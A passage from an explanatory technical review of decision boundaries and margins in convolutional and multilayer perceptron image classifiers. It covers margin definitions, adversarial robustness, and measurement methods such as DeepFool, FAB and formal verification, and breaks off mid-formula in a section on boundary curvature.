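# Decision boundaries of convolutional and multilayer perceptron networks: how margins change in training and what they say about robustness and generalisation

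## What are decision boundaries and margins?

An image classifier divides the space of possible images into regions and assigns a class to each. The decision boundary is the border between these regions, where two classes tie for the classifier's highest score. An image's margin, in the simplest sense, is its distance to that border. Researchers measure boundaries and margins in neural networks for two main reasons. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change to land in the wrong class, so margins help indicate how well a network withstands tampering. An older theory of simpler classifiers also links wide margins to good accuracy on new data, and researchers want to know whether that link holds for neural networks.

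*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) warns that researchers use "margin" interchangeably for three different quantities, and theorists have added a fourth. Only some of these are distances between images and the decision boundary.

### Networks, logits and loss

A network takes in an image as a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is 784 numbers, and a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10 is 3,072. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit.

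Between input and logits stands a chain of layers. In the notation of Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, h₀ is the input x, each layer ℓ computes hℓ = φℓ(hℓ₋₁), and a final step turns the last h into logits. The vectors h are the network's activations. In a multilayer perceptron each φ multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The usual function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with two layers of weights therefore computes

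h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), z = W₂h + b₂,

where z is the vector of logits. The nonlinearity is essential. Without it, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows, the two layers collapse into the single linear layer z = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and stacking more layers adds nothing.

A convolutional network follows the same scheme with restricted weights. Each output of a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the layer's input, and the same small grid of weights is used for every patch. Pooling layers shrink the result by keeping the largest value, or the average, of each neighbourhood. Mouton's network for CIFAR-10, a typical small example, has four convolutional layers with 3-by-3 grids, and each layer produces twice as many output maps as the one before. Two max-pooling layers reduce the maps from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8, an average-pooling layer then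 reduces each map to a single number, and a fully connected layer of 400 units follows. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, so the definitions below cover both kinds of network.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. This keeps the classes in the same order, so it does not move the boundary. The cross-entropy loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability of its true class y, and gradient descent trains the network by changing the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images. A little algebra puts the loss in a more telling form:

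loss = log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y)), summing over the wrong classes j.

The loss depends only on the differences between logits. It keeps falling as long as the true class's logit increases relative to the others, but it never reaches zero.

### The boundary

With two classes a single score g(x) is enough, namely the difference between the two logits. Positive scores mean one class and negative scores the other, and the boundary is the set where g(x) = 0. Take a linear classifier for "images" of two pixels:

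g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10.

A linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 has the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 as its decision boundary. The point (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so it is on the positive side.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary of a network with more than two classes as the set of inputs at which two classes share the largest output. A tie below the largest output does not count. For example, the logits for cat and dog may be equal at a picture whose truck logit is far higher, and a small change to that picture leaves the prediction at truck. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition that counts any tie between a given pair of classes. Both definitions give the same distance from an image to the boundary if one of the pair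 is the predicted class and the distance is to the nearest tie between it and any other class. This is because, moving away from the image, the first class to match the predicted class's output is tied with it for the largest output.

### Input margins and the choice of norm

The input margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that moves it to the decision boundary. This size is measured with a norm, such as the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, or the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

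For a linear classifier, Elsayed and colleagues give both distances as the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of l2 is l2, and the dual of l-infinity is the l1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, the l2 norm of the weights (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the point (4, 2) lies at an l2 distance of 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4). The l1 norm of the weights is 7, so the l-infinity distance is 10/7, or about 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by 10/7 reduces the score by 10, to zero.

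The l-infinity distance is smaller because that norm counts only the largest change to any one pixel. Once one pixel has changed by 1.43, changing the other by the same amount doesn't increase the distance. With two pixels the difference between the norms is small, but it grows with the size of the image. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels whose weights all have the same absolute value, the l2 distance is 28 times the l-infinity distance. A reported margin of 0.1 therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the pixel values, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

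Deep networks have no such formula for the distance to the decision boundary, because their scores are not linear in the input. Elsayed and colleagues call the exact computation intractable, and researchers estimate the distance with search algorithms instead.

### Output margins and why they need normalising

The output margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. It is popular largely because one pass through the network gives it exactly, but it does not measure the input's distance to the decision boundary.

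The linear example shows how output margin differs from distance. If the positive class has the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the other class has a constant logit of 0, and (4, 2) belongs to the positive class, then its output margin is 10. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten changes the score to 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 100 and raises the output margin to 100. The boundary 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 100 is the same line as before, so the distances are still 100/50 = 2 and 100/70 ≈ 1.43, but the cross-entropy loss at the point drops from about 0.00005 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Training can therefore lower the loss and raise every output margin without moving the boundary. Ng (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, makes the same point by doubling the weights, using the older terms "functional margin" for the output margin of a linear classifier and "geometric margin" for the distance.

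The problem also occurs outside toy cases. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The second network could only memorise its labels, because random labels contain no pattern that applies to new images. Yet the two networks' output margins had similar distributions. Dividing the margins by a measure of complexity based on the norms of the layers' weights separated the distributions.

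A simpler correction works for homogeneous networks, those whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all their weights are multiplied by c. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that ReLU networks without biases have this property, fully connected or convolutional, and that the power L equals the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its logits by 2³ = 8. The normalised margin is therefore

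(smallest output margin on the training set) / ‖θ‖ᴸ,

where ‖θ‖ is the l2 norm of all the weights taken as one long vector. It is a single number for the whole training set, and the worst-placed training image fixes it. Suppose (4, 2) is that image in the linear example, and leave the bias out of the norm. The normalised margin is then 10/5 = 2 before the multiplication by ten and 100/50 = 2 after it.

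The normalised margin equals the l2 input margin here only because the classifier is linear. Lyu and Li note that for fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the l2 distance from the training images to the boundary. This bound may be very loose, so the normalised margin can rise without the training images moving further from the boundary.

### Hidden-layer margins

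A hidden-layer margin is the distance to the decision boundary measured in the space of a layer's activations. It is the size of the smallest change to the activations h that, after passing through the remaining layers, gives two classes the same top score. Elsayed and colleagues used this idea to train networks with wide margins at several layers at once.

Distances measured in a hidden layer depend on the scale of its activations. We can rewrite the linear example as two steps, first h = 10x and then 0.3h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 10. Every input keeps its score, so the boundary in input space does not move. But the point (4, 2) now has the activations (40, 20), and its l2 distance to the boundary in that layer is 10/0.5 = 20 instead of 2. Any layer of a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way, so raw hidden-layer margins from two networks are not comparable. Mouton describes one remedy, dividing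 the margin by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations over a sample of images. Multiplying the activations by ten multiplies both the margin and this square root by ten, so their ratio does not change.

### Generalisation and the support vector machine

A classifier generalises well if it is accurate on new data from the same source as its training data. The generalisation gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on the new data. A network with 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy has a gap of seven percentage points. A small gap does not imply high accuracy, because a network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

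The belief that wide margins bring good generalisation comes from the support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, developed into its modern form. Many flat boundaries may separate two classes of training points without error, and the support vector machine picks the one farthest from its nearest training points. It fixes the scale of the weights by requiring every output margin to be at least 1. The nearest points then lie at an l2 distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where w is the vector of weights, so finding the widest margin means finding the smallest weights that satisfy the requirement. Those nearest points, called the support vectors, alone determine the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik first mapped their inputs into a space of very many dimensions, and found that the widest-margin boundary generalised well even in a billion dimensions. *Statistical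 Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a wide margin limits the capacity of linear classifiers to fit arbitrary labels, whatever the number of dimensions. Theorists refined such results for decades, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a bound that no one can improve by more than a constant factor. These results concern flat boundaries in a space fixed before training, whereas a deep network learns its own representation and its boundary in pixel space is not flat.

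### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network's answer wrong. The change can be too faint to see. In *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, Guo and Zhang (2021) show a photograph that ResNet-50, a standard network, mistakes for a purse after such a change. They had to magnify the change tenfold to make it visible in print.

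No change smaller than an image's input margin can alter the predicted class, and for a correctly classified image the smallest adversarial change is the shortest step across the boundary. In the linear example, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 1.4 cannot flip the class of the point (4, 2). If the limit is 1.5, the attacker can flip it by lowering both pixels by 1.5 to reach (2.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.5.

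Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. If the attack were perfect, this would be the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with an input margin larger than that size. Real attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples, so a published robust accuracy may be too high. Mickisch and colleagues note that stronger attacks broke most proposed defences soon after their publication.

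They describe adversarial training as the most reliable defence. Each training step perturbs the images, within an allowed size, to raise the loss, and then updates the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. This changes how large weights affect the loss. In the linear example, the worst l-infinity change of size ε lowers the score of (4, 2) from 10 to 10 − 7ε. At ε = 2 the score is −4, and multiplying the weights and bias by ten makes it −40, which raises the loss. Training has to move the boundary to classify this perturbed point correctly.

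Without such measures, accurate image classifiers have very small input margins. Mickisch and colleagues conclude from the consistent success of attacks that the boundary of a conventional deep network seems to lie close to almost every input image. The same networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so the boundary must be close in a few directions and much further away in most others. Deep networks with such boundaries still classify most new images correctly, although the reasoning behind the support vector machine would give little ground for expecting this of a flat boundary so close to its training points.

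## How is an image's distance to the boundary measured?

For large networks, no one can compute an image's input margin exactly. Researchers sometimes estimate it from the logits and their gradients, but the estimate can be too high or too low. They also search for a close point on the other side of the boundary, which gives an upper bound on the margin, or prove that no such point exists within some radius, which gives a lower bound.

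### Why the exact distance is intractable

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the inputs that produce the same pattern of "on" and "off" ReLUs form a region in which every logit is a linear function of the pixels. Within a region the boundary is flat, so the distance formula for linear classifiers applies. The distance is hard to compute for the whole network because the nearest piece of boundary may lie in any of many regions around the image. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ regions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

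Most of these patterns never occur, but no one knows a fast method that works for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Finding the smallest change that alters a network's answer is also NP-hard, as Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

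### The first-order estimate

The cheapest method treats the network as if it were linear around the image. Let c be the predicted class, j another class, and g = z_c − z_j the gap between their logits. A small change δ to the image changes the gap by about ∇g · δ, where ∇g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels. By Hölder's inequality, this product is never larger than the norm of δ times the dual norm of ∇g, and a change in the best direction reaches that limit. The smallest change that closes the gap therefore has a size of about

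(z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖,

where the norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the change, as in the formula for linear classifiers. The estimated input margin is the smallest of these values over all other classes j. Unlike the output margin, it does not depend on the scale of the logits.

This estimate needs one pass through the network and the gradients of the logits, so Elsayed and colleagues used it in their training method. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), which compares such training methods, saves more time by computing the estimate only for the class with the second-largest logit. Another class's boundary may be nearer. For example, if the second-largest logit is behind by 2 and that gap has a slope of 1, the gap closes after a distance of 2, while another class with a gap of 3 and a slope of 3 reaches its boundary after a distance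 of 1.

A small nonlinear example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that the gap between two classes, for an image of two pixels, is

g(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ − 2.

The boundary is then the parabola x₂ = 1 − x₁²/2. At the point (1, 2), the gap is 3 and the gradient (2x₁, 2) is (2, 2), with an l2 norm of √8 ≈ 2.83, so the estimated l2 distance is 3/2.83 ≈ 1.06. The nearest boundary point is (0.47, 0.89), at a distance of 1.23, so the estimate is 14% too short. This is because the gradient shrinks on the way to the boundary, so the gap closes more slowly than it did at the start. The estimate is too long where the gradient grows on the way, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance.

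### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced *DeepFool*, which repeats the first-order step until the class changes. With two classes and the l2 norm, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − g(xᵢ) ∇g(xᵢ) / ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖².

Each step goes to the point where the boundary would be if the gap were linear, and the next step starts there with a new gradient. This is Newton's method for finding a zero of g. In the example, the first two steps from (1, 2) are:

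- At (1, 2) the gap is 3, the gradient is (2, 2) and its squared length is 8. The step is −(3/8)(2, 2) = (−0.75, −0.75), which leads to (0.25, 1.25).
- At (0.25, 1.25) the gap is 0.5625, the gradient is (0.5, 2) and its squared length is 4.25. The step is −(0.5625/4.25)(0.5, 2) ≈ (−0.066, −0.265), which leads to (0.184, 0.985).

The gap is now 0.004. Steps like these often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02. In the example, this gives the point (0.167, 0.965), where the gap is −0.04 and the class has changed. The total change has a length of 1.33, 8% more than the true distance.

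With more than two classes, DeepFool makes a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary with every other class at each step, and moves the image towards the class with the smallest estimate. For l-infinity distances, each step changes every pixel by the same amount, either up or down. That amount is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the l1 norm of the gap's gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough on real networks. For GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, the average change had an l2 length 0.19% that of the image. In their comparison, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, needed changes of 4.7% to fool GoogLeNet on 90% of the images.

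Such differences can alter the conclusion of an experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, and measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool after each pass through the data. The DeepFool measurements showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass. The fast gradient sign measurements did not show this loss and overestimated the benefit of the training.

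DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point, because it computes each step from the point where the previous one ended, not from the original image. In the example, it reaches the parabola at about (0.18, 0.98) and stops, although (0.47, 0.89) is closer to the starting point.

### FAB and other searches for the smallest change

Croce and Hein designed the fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, to correct this. Like DeepFool, it replaces the boundary with a flat approximation at the current point. It then finds the point on that approximation nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The point nearest to the original image gets at most 10% of the weight in most of their experiments.

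In the worked example, the first step is the same as DeepFool's because the current point is still the original image. At (0.25, 1.25), the flat approximation is the line 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.0625. DeepFool's next point on this line is (0.184, 0.985), while the line's nearest point to the original is (0.713, 0.853). Averaging these points with weights of 90% and 10% gives (0.237, 0.972), which is 1.28 from the original, compared with 1.30 for DeepFool's point.

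FAB also continues after the class has changed. It moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and repeats the update, following the boundary towards closer points. In the example, one step back and one more update reduce the distance to about 1.25. The full attack adds a small overshoot to each step, restarts from random points near the image, and ends with a short search along the line between the image and the best point found. FAB also accounts for the limits on pixel values exactly when it computes each step, while DeepFool clips the values afterwards.

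These refinements can greatly change the measured robustness. Croce and Hein attacked six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at five perturbation sizes each. With l2 perturbations, the average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In one case DeepFool's figure was 91 percentage points above that of the best attack. FAB takes longer, though, and needed 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with only ten restarts.

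Other attacks estimate the smallest change differently. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until a chosen wrong class has the largest logit. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, fixes the allowed size in advance and takes repeated steps that raise the loss, so it must be run at many sizes to measure a distance. Its results also depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein found a defence whose robustness PGD badly overstated because of this. FAB uses gradients of logit differences and gives the same result at any scale, but it is not always the strongest attack. On a subset of ImageNet with l2 changes, PGD reduced the average robust accuracy to 31.8%, while FAB reduced it to 33.2%.

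Any search that finds a changed image with a different predicted class gives an upper bound on the input margin. The logits change continuously along the straight line from the original image x to the changed image x′, so the line must cross the boundary, and the distance from x to the boundary is at most the distance from x to x′. A poor search gives a loose bound, but the bound is still valid. If a search finds no class change, a better search might still find one, so the failed search doesn't bound the margin.

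### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound requires a guarantee about every possible change, including those that no one has tried. A simple guarantee comes from a limit on how fast the logits can change. A function g has the Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. Let g be the gap between the predicted class and class j, and let x* be a boundary point at which these two classes tie. Then g(x*) = 0, and the inequality becomes g(x) ≤ L ‖x − x*‖. Dividing by L gives

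‖x − x*‖ ≥ g(x) / L.

The nearest boundary point may involve any of the other classes, so the bound on the input margin is the smallest such ratio over all j. If the same constant L holds for every gap and the network classifies the image correctly, the bound is the output margin divided by L. This bound resembles the first-order estimate, but it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the image.

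In the worked example, the slope grows without limit as x₁ grows, so no single constant bounds it everywhere, but a local constant is enough. Within a distance of 1 from the point (1, 2), x₁ is at most 2, so the gradient (2x₁, 2) has a length of at most √20 ≈ 4.47. The gap of 3 therefore can't close within a distance of 3/4.47 ≈ 0.67. The local constant is valid over that distance because 0.67 is less than 1. Together with DeepFool's result, this places the distance to the boundary between 0.67 and 1.33. The true distance is 1.23.

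For a deep ReLU network, multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector gives a valid Lipschitz constant, because ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. This constant is usually much larger than necessary. If it overstates the real stretching by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the certified distance is 1,024 times too small. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. Researchers can estimate a local constant by sampling gradients around the image, but the sample may miss the steepest slope, so the estimate does not give a guaranteed bound.

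### Lower bounds from formal verification

Verification programs examine the network's layers directly to check whether the network assigns a different class to any input within a distance ε of the image. Finding such an input makes ε an upper bound on the margin, and proving that none exists makes it a lower bound. Repeating the check with ε halfway between the two bounds gives the margin to any desired precision.

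The program Reluplex writes the network as a set of linear equations with one extra constraint for each ReLU. It starts with values that may violate some of these constraints and corrects them step by step. When corrections are not enough, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off. Splitting on all n ReLUs would produce the 2ⁿ cases that make the problem hard, but often only a few splits are needed. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

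Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reached much larger networks by turning the question into a standard optimisation problem. Suppose that the input u of a ReLU lies between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit m > 0. Its output v then satisfies

v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ m·a, v ≤ u − l(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. If a = 1, the constraints force v = u, and if a = 0, they force v = 0. Each ReLU that can switch adds one such yes-or-no variable, and these variables make the problem slow to solve. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign for all allowed changes needs none.

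When only small changes to an image are allowed, most ReLUs stay fixed, which explains much of the method's speed. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image, but 58 seconds when they computed the limits for all possible images instead of only those near the given one. They verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For an MNIST classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1 and l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

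These are complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time. Incomplete verifiers replace the set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. If no point in the larger set changes the class, the image is safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive. *PROVEN* (2018) presents certified lower bounds of this kind as the practical alternative to the exact distance. Ngnawé and colleagues still describe large modern image classifiers as a challenge for both kinds of verifier. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues the work on complete methods, building on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks.

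Exact distances on small networks can also be used to check the searches. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units to search for the smallest l-infinity change that would move each of ten images into each of the nine other classes. Reluplex finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

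Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because the search had settled in a local minimum. Random starting points helped little, although a small first step in the right direction led the search to the true minimum. No one knows whether attacks come equally close on large networks, because no one has the exact distances for them.

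### Exact boundaries on a two-dimensional slice

The exact boundary is easier to compute within a flat slice of the input space. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes it within a polygon that the user chooses, typically in the plane through three images. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the polygon into regions. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer's ReLUs also switch along straight lines, which divide the region further. The program repeats this for every layer. In each final region the logits are linear, and the boundary is the line segment on which the top two tie.

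The method works on fully connected and convolutional networks whose components are all piecewise linear. It found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a network with one hidden layer and eight million weights. For VGG16, a deep convolutional network with 138 million weights, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. In one comparison on MNIST, a slice contained 318 regions for a multilayer perceptron and 8,814 for a convolutional network with slightly fewer weights.

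The result is exact only within the slice. For an image in the slice, the nearest boundary point found there gives an upper bound on the input margin, because a closer point may lie outside the slice. A plane through three photographs contains only weighted combinations of them and is unlikely to include the direction of the smallest adversarial change among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The review *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work. SplineCam is therefore better suited to showing how the boundary runs between particular images than to measuring margins. To measure how much boundary a network has overall, researchers use random sampling instead.

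### When the output margin can stand in for distance

The searches and proofs are all too slow for some uses, such as checking each new image in a working system. The output margin can be calculated directly from the network's prediction, so Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether it could at least rank images by their input margin. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller output margin. They compute the output margin for the predicted class instead of the true one, which makes no difference for correctly classified images.

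Margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for a threshold on the output margin to detect the images within any given distance ε of the boundary. In a margin-consistent network, every ε has a threshold that separates these images from the rest. In an inconsistent network, some image has a smaller input margin than another but a larger output margin. If ε lies between their input margins, no threshold classifies both images correctly.

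A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that output margins rank images in the same order as their distances to the boundary. If L = 10 and two images are 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary, their output margins can be at most 1 and 2. The margins could still be 0.9 and 0.5, so that the closer image has the larger margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore tested 32 adversarially robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the l-infinity input margins of 10,000 test images with FAB and used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the images under the two margins. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins, minus the share that have opposite orders. In 30 of the networks τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A value of 0.75 means the orders agree for about seven pairs in eight.

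The other two networks had values of 0.28 and 0.43. Their training methods, MMA and DyART, both enlarge input margins directly, so a method can push the boundary away from images without making the output margin a good guide to distance. Across all the networks, consistency did not depend on robust accuracy. The network with 0.43 had one of the highest robust accuracies in the test, at 63.9%.

The two networks with low τ were also worse at detecting images near the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues set the threshold on the output margin to catch 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary. This also flagged between 12% and 33% of the images further away in the 30 consistent networks, and about 83% in the other two. For those two, a small extra network trained to predict input margins from the activations of the last hidden layer raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. That layer therefore still contained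 some information about distance that the output margin had lost.

The input margins in this study are upper bounds found by a search. A stronger combination of attacks gave similar robust accuracies, with an average difference of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. A more important limit is that the study tested only robust networks. In an ordinary network, nearly every image lies within 8/255 of the boundary, so a detector has little to separate. The results also apply only to the order of images within one network, not to comparisons between networks.

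### Sensitivity does not locate the boundary

Another signal that takes little computation is sensitivity, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in the input. Sensitivity can be expected to be high at the boundary, where the answer changes, and several studies observed this using Lyapunov exponents, which physicists use to measure how fast nearby trajectories separate. For a network, the exponent is the logarithm of the sensitivity, divided by the number of layers, so both peak in the same places.

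Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) showed in *Dynamics to decision* that the expectation depends on which output one measures. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² in every direction. The best possible boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two means. Let r be the signed distance of an input from this surface, and let α be the distance between the means divided by σ². The correct probability p of the positive class is then

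p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αr)).

The sensitivity of this probability is αp(1 − p). It peaks at α/4 on the boundary, where p = 1/2, and falls towards zero on both sides. But the logit that minimises the average cross-entropy loss is αr, and its sensitivity is α everywhere. The two outputs describe the same classifier with the same boundary. With α = 2, the probability's sensitivity falls from 0.5 on the boundary to 0.035 at a distance of 2, while the logit's stays at 2.

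Whether sensitivity peaks on the boundary also depends on the loss function. If training minimises the squared difference between the output and a target of +1 or −1, the best output is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the +1 class, and its sensitivity peaks on the boundary. With three classes whose means form an equilateral triangle, however, even the sensitivity of the probabilities can have a local minimum on the boundary. This happens near the point where all three classes meet, on the part of the boundary where the two tied classes each have a probability below about 0.379.

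The sensitivity of a hidden layer is an even less reliable guide to the boundary. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden activations, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), whose output uses only the first. The hidden layer's sensitivity is 1.01 at the boundary, x₁ = 0, but 2.04 at x₁ = 1, because the unused activation changes fastest there.

These idealised examples show why the first-order estimate divides a logit gap by its gradient instead of using the gradient alone. In the two-class Gaussian case, the gap αr divided by the slope α gives exactly the distance r. The same calculation with probabilities overestimates the distance away from the boundary. For α = 2 and a true distance of 2, it gives about 13.6, because the probability has almost stopped changing at that point.

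## What shape does the boundary have near an image?

Networks that fail under tiny worst-case changes often withstand much larger random ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest changes that would make a multilayer perceptron misread MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. In a space with many dimensions, a nearly flat boundary close to the image would produce this gap.

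### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much further a random change must go. Their argument starts from a flat boundary with the score g(x) = w · x + b, where w is the vector of weights. The l2 input margin of an image is r = |g(x)|/‖w‖. Moving the image by a distance t along a unit vector v changes the score by t(w · v), so the image reaches the boundary at the distance

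|t| = |g(x)| / |w · v| = r / |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between v and w. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), the point (4, 2) is 2 from the boundary. Along the first pixel's axis the cosine is 3/5, so the distance is 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33.

For a random direction in d dimensions, the squares of its cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Taking w as one of the axes gives a typical cosine of 1/√d and a typical distance to the boundary of √d · r. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random change that reaches the boundary must typically be about 55 times as long as the shortest change that reaches it. The distance varies widely, and half of all random lines through the image meet the boundary more than about 82r away.

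The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions. Projecting w onto the subspace keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length, so the nearest boundary point in the subspace is about √(d/m) · r away. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large as the smallest possible.

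A curved boundary follows the same rule if it is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues (2016) measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides, and define κ as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits everywhere. A boundary with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2 over a sideways distance t. A change in the subspace must have length about √(d/m) · r to reach the boundary, so the departure is about κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d. They prove that, for large m, if κr is at most about 0.2m/d, the distance in the subspace is very likely to lie between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · r. The condition is strictest for a single random direction, where κr would have to be below 0.00007 on CIFAR-10.

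They tested the rule on LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger convolutional networks for ImageNet. Using 1,000 images per network and subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, they found average distances between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This agreement is indirect evidence of flatness, because they could not estimate κ in so many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices, which showed little bending except at corners where the boundaries with two different classes meet.

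Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed the scaling with PGD attacks on convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For l2 changes, the success rate depended on the size of the change multiplied by √(m/d), as the flat-boundary rule predicts. For l-infinity changes, it depended on the size multiplied by m/d, so an attacker limited to 1% of the pixels needs changes 100 times as large. A flat boundary predicts this too, because the l-infinity distance to it is the score divided by the l1 norm of the weights, and a random 1% of the pixels accounts for about 1% of that norm.

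### Principal curvatures

Principal curvatures show whether the boundary bends in every direction or only in a few, which a single number such as κ does not. The curvature of a curve drawn on paper at a given point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has curvature 0. A surface can bend differently in different directions. For example, a cylinder of radius 2 has curvature 1/2 around its circumference and 0 along its length.

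For a decision boundary, let F be the difference between the two tied classes' logits. Choose a direction v that lies along the boundary, and slice the boundary with the plane through v and the gradient of F. The slice is a curve, and for a unit vector v its curvature is, up to sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

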